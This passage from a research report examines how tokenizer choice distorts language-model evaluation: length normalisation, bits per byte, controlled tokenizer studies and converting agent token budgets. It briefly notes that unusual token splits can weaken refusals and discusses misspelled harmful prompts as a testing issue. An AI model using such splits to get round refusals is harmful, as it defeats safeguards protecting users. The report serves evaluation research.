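| Bits per token, tokenizer B | 8/2 = 4 | 11/4 = 2.75 | Exfiltrate it |
| Bits per character or byte | 8/9 = 0.89 | 11/13 = 0.85 | Exfiltrate it |

Dividing by tokens makes one model look safe and the other unsafe, even though their probabilities are identical. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) warns of this problem. Dividing by characters removes the dependence on the tokenizer but can still favour long options. Here it gives both models the same result, which is the opposite of the result from total bits.

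*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found that, in a grammar test, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average score per token than their one-token plurals after the early stages of training, whichever form was correct. This is probably because the second part of a word is easy to predict from the first, which raises the average.

*Evalita-LLM* (2025) points out that dividing by bytes and dividing by characters give nearly the same result in English. It says that a widely used testing program normalises scores by bytes, but *Beyond Metrics* reports that the program uses characters. The choice wouldn't matter in a test written entirely in Cyrillic letters, because each letter takes two bytes, so dividing by bytes instead of characters would halve every score. It can matter when the options mix alphabets. If a Cyrillic and a Latin option have the same number of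 letters and the same total bits, dividing by bytes favours the Cyrillic one.

Another correction compares an option's probability after the question with its probability without the question. This removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any context, but it takes extra computation. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also describes the alternative of listing the options in the prompt and scoring only their letters, which makes the scored strings equally short. This works only if the model can use the letters. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 models from two tokenizer studies this way, and all performed at chance.

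The choice of length correction matters most when a test compares a short refusal with a long harmful plan, and little when the options are "yes" and "no" or have similar lengths. Testers can check whether the choice affects their results by dividing the same saved probabilities by the number of tokens, characters and bytes in turn, without rerunning the model.

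## Does the tokenizer change how a model behaves as well as how its text is counted?

A model learns language through the tokens it trains on. In an example from *TokSuite*, a model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" if the tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", but has to learn "dogs" separately if it is a single token. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites earlier research finding that giving a string its own token can make a model assign it up to 17 times the probability it would have as two tokens.

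Suppose two models have the same safety training, but one refuses 95% of misspelled harmful requests and the other refuses 90%, because the second model's tokenizer breaks misspelled words into less familiar pieces. Counting prompts and answers in characters instead of tokens would not change the five-point gap. To find out how much of such a gap comes from the tokenizer, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizers.

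### Equal tokens or equal text

Even then, something else has to vary, either the amount of text if the models train on equal numbers of tokens, or the amount of computation if they train on equal text. A developer with a fixed computing budget would want to compare models at equal tokens. Comparing them at equal text comes closer to isolating the effect of how the text is split.

*TokSuite* mainly compares models trained on the same number of tokens. It describes fourteen models with the same architecture, each with about a billion parameters outside the vocabulary and about 100 billion training tokens in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. A token that appears in more than one vocabulary starts training with the same values in each model that has it. The models therefore trained on different amounts of text. The one with ByT5's tokenizer, which gives every byte its own token,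 trained on about 100 gigabytes, while the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471 gigabytes.

*TokSuite* defends this choice by arguing that some models would train for too long or too short a time if all were given the same amount of text. As a check, it also reports on four models trained on identical text, which came to 100 billion tokens with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 170 billion with the tokenizer of Comma, an open model.

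Vocabulary size is harder to remove from the comparison. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) calculate that vocabulary alone makes the fourteen models range in total size from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

### Typing errors and decorated text

The *TokSuite* benchmark starts with simple multiple-choice questions that most of the models answer correctly, such as naming the capital of France. Native speakers then altered the questions as people do when typing, for example by misspelling a word or using the wrong keyboard. A model's score is the share of its original accuracy that it loses on the altered questions.

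| Tokenizer | Typing and scanning errors, English | Decorative characters | All categories | All categories, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 51% | 17% | |
| XGLM | 12% | 11% | 22% | |
| ByT5 | 14% | 53% | 22% | |
| Comma | 11% | 61% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 | 16% | 57% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 59% | 26% | 23% |
| Qwen 3 | 16% | 57% | 26% | 25% |
| Tekken | 14% | 54% | 27% | |

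The effect is clearest in the column for decorative characters, such as circled letters. XGLM's tokenizer turns them into plain letters before splitting the text, and XGLM lost 11% of its accuracy, while every other model lost more than half. The drawback is that XGLM can't reproduce the original styling.

Small changes in notation could also matter a lot. All fourteen models identified m^3 as a unit of volume. Only eight did when it was written between dollar signs, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two did when the 3 was also in curly brackets.

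Most of the differences in the overall score are less certain. In *TokSuite*, three runs with the Llama tokenizer that differed only in their random starting values lost 24%, 26% and 27%. If the other tokenizers vary as much between runs, thirteen equally robust models would typically span about five points, which is the actual gap between XGLM and Tekken. Many of the differences pass *TokSuite*'s significance tests, but those tests compare one trained model per tokenizer, so they don't measure variation between runs. In the equal-text runs, Comma's lead over the other three disappeared.

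This kind of variation doesn't easily explain a loss as low as TokenMonster's 17%. Its tokenizer limits the number of ways the same word can be split, and *TokSuite* suggests that this consistency keeps the loss low. But the TokenMonster model also started from a lower score, averaging 76% on the seven sets of unaltered questions, compared with 86% for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. After losses of 17% and 26%, both would answer about 63% or 64% of the altered questions correctly, so the model with the smaller loss isn't clearly better on messy text.

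A safety test that uses misspelled or decorated prompts has the same problem. A model may fail to refuse such a prompt because its safety training doesn't cover it, or because the model can't tell what it says.

### Why released models can't settle the question

*TokSuite* also runs its benchmark on released models, and the results for Qwen 3 support its warning that such models differ in more than their tokenizers. The *TokSuite* model with Qwen 3's tokenizer lost 26% of its accuracy, while Qwen's own models, which use the same tokenizer, lost between 11% and 17%. Differences in size and training therefore changed the score by up to 15 points with the tokenizer held fixed, compared with a range of 10 points across all fourteen tokenizers.

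*TokSuite*'s conclusion that tokenizer design is "the dominant factor" in robustness is too strong. Its main evidence is that models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the Llama tokenizer lost similar shares of their accuracy (26%, 26% and 22%). That suggests size matters little by itself, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the amount and variety of training data.

A low score can also be misleading, because a model that starts with low accuracy has little to lose. The released XGLM model lost only 9%, the least in its group, but it had answered only half of the unaltered questions correctly. In Farsi its accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing among four options.

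### Scores on ordinary tests

Lopardo and colleagues gave the fourteen *TokSuite* models a wider range of tests. The gap between the best and worst models' average scores was 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on the language, with a mean of 4.5. The gap between two tokenizers picked at random would usually be about a third as large. On a test of analogies, however, scores ranged from 36% to 82%.

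Models with larger vocabularies tended to score higher, perhaps partly because of their extra parameters, but the link was significant only in Italian. Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 tokenizer measures, including compression, across 159 models from three collections, and none consistently predicted scores. A developer's tokenizer ratio *r* therefore does not reliably show whether its tokenizer helps or harms the model.

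Meister varied the tokenizer more systematically, changing the algorithm, the rules for splitting text before merging, and the text used to build the vocabulary. The paper covers 46 tokenizers with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and a 24-layer network with 1.27 billion parameters. Schaeffer and Koyejo later analysed 85 tokenizers from the same project. The public collection, *Tokenizer ablations*, now has 220 models and 94 tokenizers.

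According to *Tokenizer ablations*, all models in a group train on the same documents in the same order. Schaeffer and Koyejo report that their 85 models have 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters and were each trained on 9.0 to 10.5 billion tokens. This design comes much closer than *TokSuite*'s to giving models equal amounts of text, but the models still differ somewhat in size and computation.

On four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, the scores of these 85 models varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated runs with one tokenizer. If both figures are standard deviations, the tokenizer accounts for roughly 30% to 80% of the variance, depending on the test, and chance for the rest. Comparing a single pair of models is therefore weak evidence of which tokenizer is better.

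Meister's results also show how one property of a tokenizer can be confounded with another. Models whose tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits, counted from the right, tended to score worse on grammar, but the tokenizer's algorithm is a more likely cause than the grouping. The five tokenizers built with the Unigram algorithm all gave each digit its own token, and their models had some of the best grammar scores, at 82% to 84%. When just one of those five tokenizers was removed, the correlation between digit grouping and grammar was no longer significant.

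### Larger effects outside English

Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, trained models with six tokenizers at two sizes, 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on the same collection of mostly English text. The tokenizer made little difference on English tests, and how the tokenizers ranked at one size didn't predict how they ranked at the other. At the larger size, average reasoning scores ranged from 54.7% to 56.3%.

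In translation, however, the six tokenizers ranked in almost the same order at both model sizes after the models were trained further on translated text. The small model with the tokenizer of Aya 23, which covers 23 languages, translated better than the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer, although the large model had several times as many parameters.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, studied this language by language. They trained 123 models, and their main comparison covers 54 tokenizer–model pairs with the same network, data sources and budget of about 9.2 billion tokens. Because the budget was set in tokens, the amount of text could differ between models. They measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages, which is only a weak guide to its scores on tasks.

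Changing the tokenizer made more difference than changing the random seed in all 31 languages. The effect was generally larger in languages with less training data, although Chinese, which had plenty, was the most sensitive on the main measure. The best tokenizer also depended on the language, so one that helps a model in English may hurt its performance in Ukrainian. Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers were the best in at least one language. For a typical pair, the tokenizer that did better in one language also did better in another about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

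Giving neglected languages more of the vocabulary can make a model's predictions worse. Meister and colleagues built one tokenizer from a mixture in which the languages with the least model training data had the largest shares. Predictions became worse on average, and those for Tamil, which had the largest share, worsened most. They suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn what its many new tokens meant. The decline for Tamil was about half as large when no training document appeared twice.

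Meister and colleagues also tested whether training models on equal numbers of tokens had distorted their results. In 25 comparisons that each changed one feature of the tokenizer, matching the amount of text instead reversed only one result. Matching text rather than tokens mattered more for their findings about compression. Models made better predictions in languages that their tokenizers compressed better, but after an adjustment for the amount of training text, this link was significant in only one of four versions of the analysis. Much of the apparent benefit of longer tokens may come from training on more text.

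Chiu found a similar divide between English and other languages without training any models. Of the 24 tokenizers in that study, 22 belonged to models with published scores on English tests. No tokenizer measure correlated significantly with those scores, and the correlations weakened further after Chiu controlled for model size. This is weak evidence that tokenizers don't matter in English, because the tokenizers were all fairly similar on English text and the models differed in many other ways.

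For seven of the models, Chiu also compared scores in 11 languages. The models scored higher in languages where the tokenizer kept a larger share of words whole. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a score 5.7 points higher, or 4.3 points higher after adjusting for the number of Wikipedia articles in the language.

The adjustment is meant to address the main objection, which Chiu accepts. A developer who collects a lot of French text will usually have both a tokenizer that suits French and a model trained on a lot of it. But Wikipedia is only a rough stand-in for the real training data, which developers rarely describe by language.

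Chiu's comparison of five sizes of Qwen2.5 can't remove this confound either. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by 34.9 points in English, where the tokenizer keeps 64% of words whole, and by 25.8 in Hindi, where it keeps 4%. But all five models have the same tokenizer, so the comparison is between languages, and the models probably trained on far more English than Hindi. The experiments that changed only the tokenizer are better evidence that the tokenizer matters outside English, though they used much smaller models.

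### Refusals and other safety behaviour

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh et al., 2025) found that splitting the same text into tokens in an unusual way can weaken a model's refusals. This compares different splits within the same model, so it doesn't show whether one developer's standard tokenizer leads to stronger refusals than another's.

We found no experiments that change only the tokenizer and then measure refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. The controlled studies above don't measure the errors of safety classifiers either. Most of their models have had no safety training, and *TokSuite* lists tests of instruction-following models as future work.

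The closest results come from two tests of misinformation and bias that Lotz and colleagues ran. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer ranked first of six at the small size and second to last at the large one, so the differences look like chance.

CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one about another group. An unbiased model would score about 50%. At the small size, the model with GPT-4's tokenizer scored 59.3%, while the other five scored 62% to 64%. At the large size, it scored 62.5%, while the others scored 67% to 69%. A gap that appears at both sizes is less likely to be due to chance, but it may still not reflect a difference in bias. The paired sentences differ mainly in the name of a group, and the way a tokenizer splits that name can change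 the sentence's probability.

An experiment on refusals could start with the fourteen *TokSuite* models, which are public. Researchers would give each model the same safety training, with the same conversations and number of passes, and then send it the same harmful requests as text. They would let every answer finish, or cap its length in characters, and use one classifier to judge all the answers. They would also need to include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safest, and to test whether each model understands the harmful requests.

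A more conclusive experiment would train new models with different tokenizers but vocabularies of equal size, to keep the number of parameters the same. Half the models would train on the same number of tokens, and half on the same amount of text. If refusal rates differed only in the equal-token half, the amount of training text would be the likely cause. If they differed in both halves, the way the tokenizer splits words would be the better explanation.

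Each tokenizer would need several training runs, because *TokSuite*'s three Llama runs differed by up to three points. The test would also need many requests. If about 20% of attacks succeed, the measured difference between two models' success rates on HarmBench's 510 requests has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. About 1,400 requests would reduce it to 1.5.

The same models could help settle questions that Qi and colleagues' English results left open about how far into an answer safety training reaches. Researchers would give every model the same opening words of a harmful answer and check whether models with shorter tokens comply sooner. To measure classifier errors, they could train each model to label the same set of harmful and harmless texts, set each model's threshold to produce the same false-alarm rate, and count the harmful texts each one misses.

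## Which units do not depend on the tokenizer, and what does each one miss?

Testers use tokens to measure how long a text is, how much effort a result took and how well a model predicts text. Each use needs a different replacement unit. For example, characters work well for measuring the length of English answers, but they don't show how much compute a run used.

### Units of length

A text's byte count is its file size in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text online. *MYTE* (2024) explains that basic Latin letters take one byte each. Accented letters and letters in scripts such as Cyrillic, Armenian and Arabic usually take two. Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters and those of most Indian scripts take three or four. The table shows the word for "water" in four languages.

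| Language | Word | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 5 |
| Russian | вода | 4 | 8 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | 12 |
| Chinese | 水 | 1 | 3 |

Bytes per character overstate how many bytes Chinese needs, because Chinese uses fewer characters for the same content. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) therefore compares translated texts to calculate byte premiums for 1,155 languages. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes a text takes relative to its translation in a reference language. Burmese takes 3.5 times as many bytes as English, so a cap of 2,000 bytes on every answer would allow less than a third as much content in Burmese as in English.

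Counting characters avoids part of this problem, but "character" has more than one meaning. Roberts and colleagues count code points, the numbered units of the Unicode standard. They rejected bytes because the count depends on the encoding, and rejected the units a reader sees because those vary with the Unicode version and the software. The Hindi word in the table has four code points but only two units that a reader sees. An "é" can be one code point or two, and some family emoji contain five. Character counts also don't measure how much each character conveys, so a cap in characters allows more content in Chinese than in English.

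Words are easy for readers to picture, but the count depends on how a program splits the text. Splitting at spaces fails for Chinese and Japanese, and it counts a long web address as one word. Even in English, the single word *antidisestablishmentarianism* takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Word counts are adequate for comparing English essays but poor for agent transcripts full of code.

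Reference tokens are the tokens counted when every model's text is run through one agreed tokenizer. The same text then has the same length whichever model wrote it, in a unit researchers already know. But the length depends on which tokenizer is chosen. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits Hindi into more tokens than one built from many languages.

Roberts and colleagues convert to Llama 3 essay tokens slightly differently, by dividing the number of characters by a fixed rate of 4.57 characters per token. At that rate, a million digits come to 219,000 tokens. Running the Llama 3 tokenizer itself gives at least 333,000, because it never puts more than three digits in a token. A report that uses reference tokens should therefore state which method it used.

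Reference tokens also require the full text, so they cannot measure hidden reasoning. Artificial Analysis measures the speed of commercial models and explains its method in *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The company counted output with one of OpenAI's tokenizers until November 2026, when it switched to the counts that providers report. Those counts include hidden reasoning, but speeds in tokens per second no longer refer to equal amounts of text. At Playcode's rates for TypeScript, 100 tokens per second is 424 characters per second for GPT-5 and 245 for the newer Claude models.

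### Units of effort

None of the units in the next table is a token count, but a tokenizer that produces more tokens can still raise the totals in the first three by adding real work or cost.

| Unit | Can outsiders measure it on a closed model? | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | No, unless the developer publishes the model's size | Active parameters, length of context, reuse of stored work |
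| Dollars | Yes, from the bill | Price changes, caching discounts, service tier |
| Elapsed time | Yes | Hardware, load, server location, kind of output |
| Model calls | Yes | How much the agent does in each call |
| Human task time | Yes, by timing people on the same task | Their skill and familiarity with the task |

FLOP are the right unit for questions about computing resources, such as how much hardware an attacker would need, but outsiders can only guess the FLOP count for most leading models.

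Dollars are more practical. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of security agents that capped cost instead of tokens. The test did not show the agents their budgets. The testing software recorded costs throughout each run, so the results also show the success rate at every smaller budget and the cost per solved question. Like CAISI's cost comparison, this test needs no tokenizer conversion.

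But prices are business decisions. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at twice the rate of GPT-5.4 and charged 2.5 times the standard rate for priority service. $10 therefore buys a fifth as many tokens on priority GPT-5.5 as on standard GPT-5.4. A cost cap shows what a paying customer could achieve on a given date, but it is a poor way to track capability over several years unless the tester also reports token counts and prices.

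Elapsed time matters when a defender has to respond to an attack in progress, but it's hard to reproduce. Artificial Analysis repeats its speed tests every six hours and averages five days of results. It runs them from a single US region and warns that the location may favour some providers. Speed also varies with the kind of output, because some services generate text faster by guessing several tokens ahead, which works better on predictable text.

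Which agent does better can also depend on whether the budget caps time or cost. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), a coding agent discarded old parts of its conversation once the total passed a set limit. Lowering that limit from over 120,000 tokens to about 50,000 cut costs by up to a factor of three with no measurable loss of accuracy, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to re-examine code.

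Anyone running an agent can count its model calls. A cap on calls gives every agent the same number of chances to act, but one agent may issue a single command per call while another writes a program that does the work of fifty commands. Calls are a fair unit only if the agents do similar amounts of work per call or if the number of exchanges is what matters, as with attempts to log in to a server.

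Human task time describes how hard a task is, so it can replace tokens on a graph's axis but can't be used to limit a run. It also depends on who does the timing. When AISI revised its estimate for The Last Ones from 14 hours to 20, the task became 43% longer on this scale, although neither the task nor any model had changed.

### Bits per byte

To measure how well a model predicts text, researchers add up the bits it needs to encode the text. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. Let *L* be the total number of bits, *N* the number of tokens and *B* the number of bytes. The average cost per token, *L*/*N*, depends heavily on the tokenizer because *N* does. Bits per byte (BPB) divides by *B* instead:

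BPB = *L*/*B* = (*N*/*B*) × (*L*/*N*)

Bits per byte (BPB) equals tokens per byte times bits per token. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models with the full and reduced Llama 3 vocabularies. The largest model with each vocabulary scored 0.8479 and 0.8466 BPB respectively, equivalent to about 3.87 and 3.14 bits per token. In bits per token, the reduced-vocabulary model looks 19% better, although the two predict the text almost equally well.

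Many researchers call BPB independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo argue that this is wrong, and they test it with models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. With *V* tokens, each one costs log₂ *V* bits, so

BPB = (*N*/*B*) × log₂ *V*

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the compute needed for each token. On English web text, the two effects balance at a vocabulary of about 24,000.

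| Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 4.49 | 14.56 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.09 | 20.00 | 3.93 |

Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,114 tokens to about a million raises an untrained model's bits per token by 37% but reduces the number of tokens by only 12%. The best vocabulary size for untrained models varies with the text, from 504 for Hindi to 8,271 for program code and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still improving at the largest size tested, about a million tokens. The score also depends on how the vocabulary is built. At 200,000 tokens, ordinary BPE and a version that can merge across spaces differ by 0.88 bits per byte on English.

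These differences arise because the tokenizer has already been trained on text. BPE merges common strings into single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random is more likely to produce those strings.

Training can remove much of this head start. The formula for untrained models gives 3.71 bits per byte for the full Llama 3 vocabulary and 3.68 for the reduced one, a gap of about 0.03. In the trained models, the gap was 0.0013. This is only one pair of tokenizers, and training might not remove a head start as large as 0.88 so completely. Still, the results for untrained models don't show how much of a difference between two trained models comes from the tokenizer.

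### Why better prediction may not mean better answers

Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared BPB with test scores across the 85 models they took from Meister's project. Lower BPB is better, so a correlation of −1 would mean that the two measures agree perfectly. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on mathematics problems, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in those scores. The others were −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on grammar.

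Noise in the test scores explains some of this weakness, but probably not all of it, because the grammar scores were the least noisy and still had the weakest correlation. The models were also similar in size. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, earlier research found that bits per character tracked test scores across released models, which differ much more in size and training data. BPB can therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one and still fail to identify the better of two tokenizers.

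The two measures diverge partly because BPB counts every bit needed to encode the correct answer. On a multiple-choice question, those bits cover answering with one of the listed options at all, choosing the correct option, and writing it in exactly the expected form. Accuracy depends only on the choice. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, encoding the correct answer to a question in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, takes about 135 bits on average. Of these, 95.5 are for giving any listed option and 40 are for choosing the right one. Expanding the vocabulary to about a million adds 27.8 bits, but accuracy stays at chance.

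The same was true of trained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 of them on four tests, each in two formats, and analysed two collections of models separately. In all 16 cases, most of the difference in BPB between tokenizers came from how likely the models were to give any of the listed options, rather than which one they chose. A safety test of whether a model picks the harmful option should therefore score the choice directly.

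### The tokenizer trilemma

Another metric might seem able to fix these problems. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that none can have all of these properties:

- With a given tokenizer, a model that predicts the true probability of every text scores better on average than any model with different predictions.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, even if their tokenizers differ.
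- Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizers.

For example, suppose the only possible texts are *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. Tokenizer A has the tokens *a* and *b*, so its untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/4. Tokenizer B also has the token *aa*. Its untrained model gives each of its three tokens a probability of 1/3, so *aa* gets 1/3 and each other text gets 1/9. Scaled to total 1, these probabilities become 1/2 and 1/6.

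| Text | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *ab*, *ba* or *bb* | 1/4 each | 2 | 1/6 each | 2.58 |

If the four texts are equally common, A needs an average of 2 bits and B needs 2.19. If *aa* makes up half of all texts and the other three are equally common, A still needs 2 bits and B needs 1.79. Neither model has learned anything, but B's tokenizer gives it an advantage when *aa* is common.

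Suppose a metric has all three properties and the four texts are equally common, so the probabilities from A's untrained model are exactly right. Someone could train another model with tokenizer A to copy the probabilities of B's untrained model. The copy's predictions are wrong, so it must score worse than A's untrained model. But it makes the same predictions as B's untrained model, so the two must score the same. B's untrained model therefore scores worse than A's, which contradicts the requirement that untrained models tie.

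The argument works for any two tokenizers that can each reproduce every text exactly and whose untrained models make different predictions. It also requires that a model be able to represent any set of probabilities, and a fixed-size network may not be able to.

Untrained models with different tokenizers can get different BPB scores. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would remove this difference, but then two models with identical predictions could get different scores. The adjusted score would measure how much a model has improved on its starting point, which might matter a lot to a researcher studying how well a network learns, but a user who wants accurate predictions has little reason to care about it.

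Schaeffer and Koyejo accept the main defence of BPB, that it correctly measures how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text. They object to treating that number as a measure of the network alone or of its skill at tasks. Another drawback for safety work is that BPB requires the probability of every token in a given text, which outsiders can calculate for open-weight models but usually can't get for closed ones.

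### Scoring sentences across languages

BPB also doesn't work for comparing languages. Suppose a model uses 80 bits to encode an English sentence of 100 bytes and 80 bits for its Burmese translation of 350 bytes. The scores are 0.80 and 0.23 bits per byte, so the model appears to predict Burmese far better, even though it used the same number of bits for the same content.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) proposes comparing the total bits for sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by length. The evidence comes from 50 small models trained on translations of the same text, with five vocabulary sizes for each of ten languages. Scores divided by length tended to be better when the text had more of the unit used to measure length. The rank correlation was −0.94 between bits per byte and the number of bytes, −0.81 between bits per character and the number of characters, and −0.93 between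 average loss per token and the number of tokens.

Sentence totals had no significant correlation with any of these lengths. But the correlations with characters and bytes come from only ten languages, which may be too few to detect a moderate correlation. The correlation with the number of characters was −0.38.

In a test of four languages on BLOOM, a released multilingual model, only the sentence totals ranked the languages in order of their training data. Chinese ranked last by bits per byte, even though it had the second-largest share of training data among the four. Russian had very little training data but ranked first by perplexity, because the tokenizer broke it into many small pieces that were easy to predict.

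The method needs many well-translated sentences. In a comparison of English with several German versions of the same text, rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that sentence totals also can't separate a model's skill in a language from how predictable that language is. A safety researcher comparing languages could still apply the same idea to answer length, by capping answers at the length of a reference answer translated into each language instead of at a fixed number of bytes.

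### Perplexity in another tokenizer's units

Taylor and McCoy take a different approach in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. They keep perplexity but spread each model's total cost over the number of tokens that the Llama 3 tokenizer produces. If a model has a perplexity of *P* and its tokenizer produces *n* tokens where Llama 3's produces *n*_ref, then

normalised perplexity = *P*^(*n*/*n*_ref)

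Eighteen models were tested on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The Mixtral models' tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. Correcting for this difference raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B (lower is better) from 4.10 to 4.99, the largest change of any model. The correction reversed the order of four pairs of models.

| Better before correction | Better after correction | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
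|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 vs 4.74 | 4.99 vs 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 vs 6.40 | 6.68 vs 6.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 4 Scout | 8.42 vs 8.84 | 9.09 vs 8.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | 9.80 vs 10.20 | 10.63 vs 10.20 |

On any one text, this measure ranks models exactly as BPB does, because both divide the same total by a number that is the same for every model. It therefore has the same weaknesses, including the head start for some untrained models. It is more convenient because researchers can correct published perplexities if they know the two token counts for the test text. Taylor and McCoy used only one collection of articles and warn that developers can tune models to public tests.

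### Converting an evaluation budget

Suppose a tester gives Claude Opus 4.6 a budget of 10 million tokens per task, the cap McFadyen and colleagues used on TerminalBench, and wants to give Opus 5.5 a budget that holds the same amount of text. A general estimate, such as 30% more tokens with the new tokenizer, may not be accurate for the text these agents handle. The tester can instead measure the ratio between the two tokenizers' counts on the agents' own transcripts.

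McFadyen and colleagues used a similar method to convert published limits on turns and time into tokens. They looked up how many tokens each of their own runs had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped it, averaged the results for each model and took the median across models. This gives one token figure for all models, but a tester who wants to correct for tokenizers needs a separate figure for each model.

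The tester first runs both agents on a few tasks and saves everything they read and write, then uses both tokenizers to count the tokens in the same text from these transcripts. TensorZero's *Stop comparing price per million tokens* describes this kind of comparison, using the providers' official counting services. LiteLLM's *Token Counting*, the manual for a program that connects to many providers, lists such services for Claude and Gemini. For providers without one, the program uses OpenAI's tokenizer unless the user specifies the model's own. A tester who overlooks that setting could count with OpenAI's tokenizer both times and get a ratio of 1, even though the models' tokenizers differ.

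Each kind of text should count in proportion to its share of the budget, including every time the agent rereads it. A short system prompt that the agent rereads many times can therefore count for more than a long file it reads once. The table uses Playcode's measured ratios between the old and new Claude tokenizers, but the mixture of text is invented. A real conversion would take both the ratios and the mixture from the transcripts.

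| Text in an average run | Tokens, Opus 4.6 | Ratio | Tokens, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 200,000 | 1.39 | 278,000 |
| Python files | 300,000 | 1.23 | 369,000 |
| Web pages | 100,000 | 1.15 | 115,000 |
| The model's own writing | 400,000 | 1.34 | 536,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.30 | 1,298,000 |

The budget for Opus 5.5 is therefore about 13 million tokens. The compaction threshold needs the same correction, from 130,000 tokens to about 169,000.

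Hidden reasoning makes the matching budget less certain. If it accounts for half of the model's own writing and its ratio is anywhere in Anthropic's stated range of 1.0 to 1.35, the matching budget is between 12.3 million and 13.0 million tokens. At a gain of 2.8 percentage points per doubling, as on TerminalBench, that range changes the score by about 0.2 points. Leaving the budget at 10 million would lower Opus 5.5's score by about 1.1 points, so even a rough conversion removes most of the error.

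The tester should repeat the calculation on the Opus 5.5 transcripts, because that agent may read more code or write longer explanations. If the two results differ, the tester can run the comparison with both budgets to see whether the choice matters. The conversion equalises the amount of text, but the two agents may still differ in computation, cost and time.

Other researchers can repeat the conversion only if the report includes:

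- the exact model versions, the date, and the tokenizer or counting service for each model. OpenReplay, a software company, points out that Anthropic describes its service's counts as estimates and gives the billed number with each response.
- the budget in each model's own tokens, and whether it includes repeated input, cached input and hidden reasoning.
- the transcripts or, if they are too sensitive to release, the number of characters and tokens for each kind of text.
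- the measured ratios, the way the tester weighted them, and any fixed overhead subtracted from the counts.
- the compaction method and threshold. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens in total when it decided for itself when to compact, even though the maximum context was 32,000 tokens either way.
- every other limit on the run. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 57 gave no cost limit, 47 gave no time limit, and 28 didn't state how many answers an agent could submit.
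- the number of tokens each run had used when it succeeded, and the share of runs that exhausted the budget. With these, readers can apply a different ratio without running the agents again.
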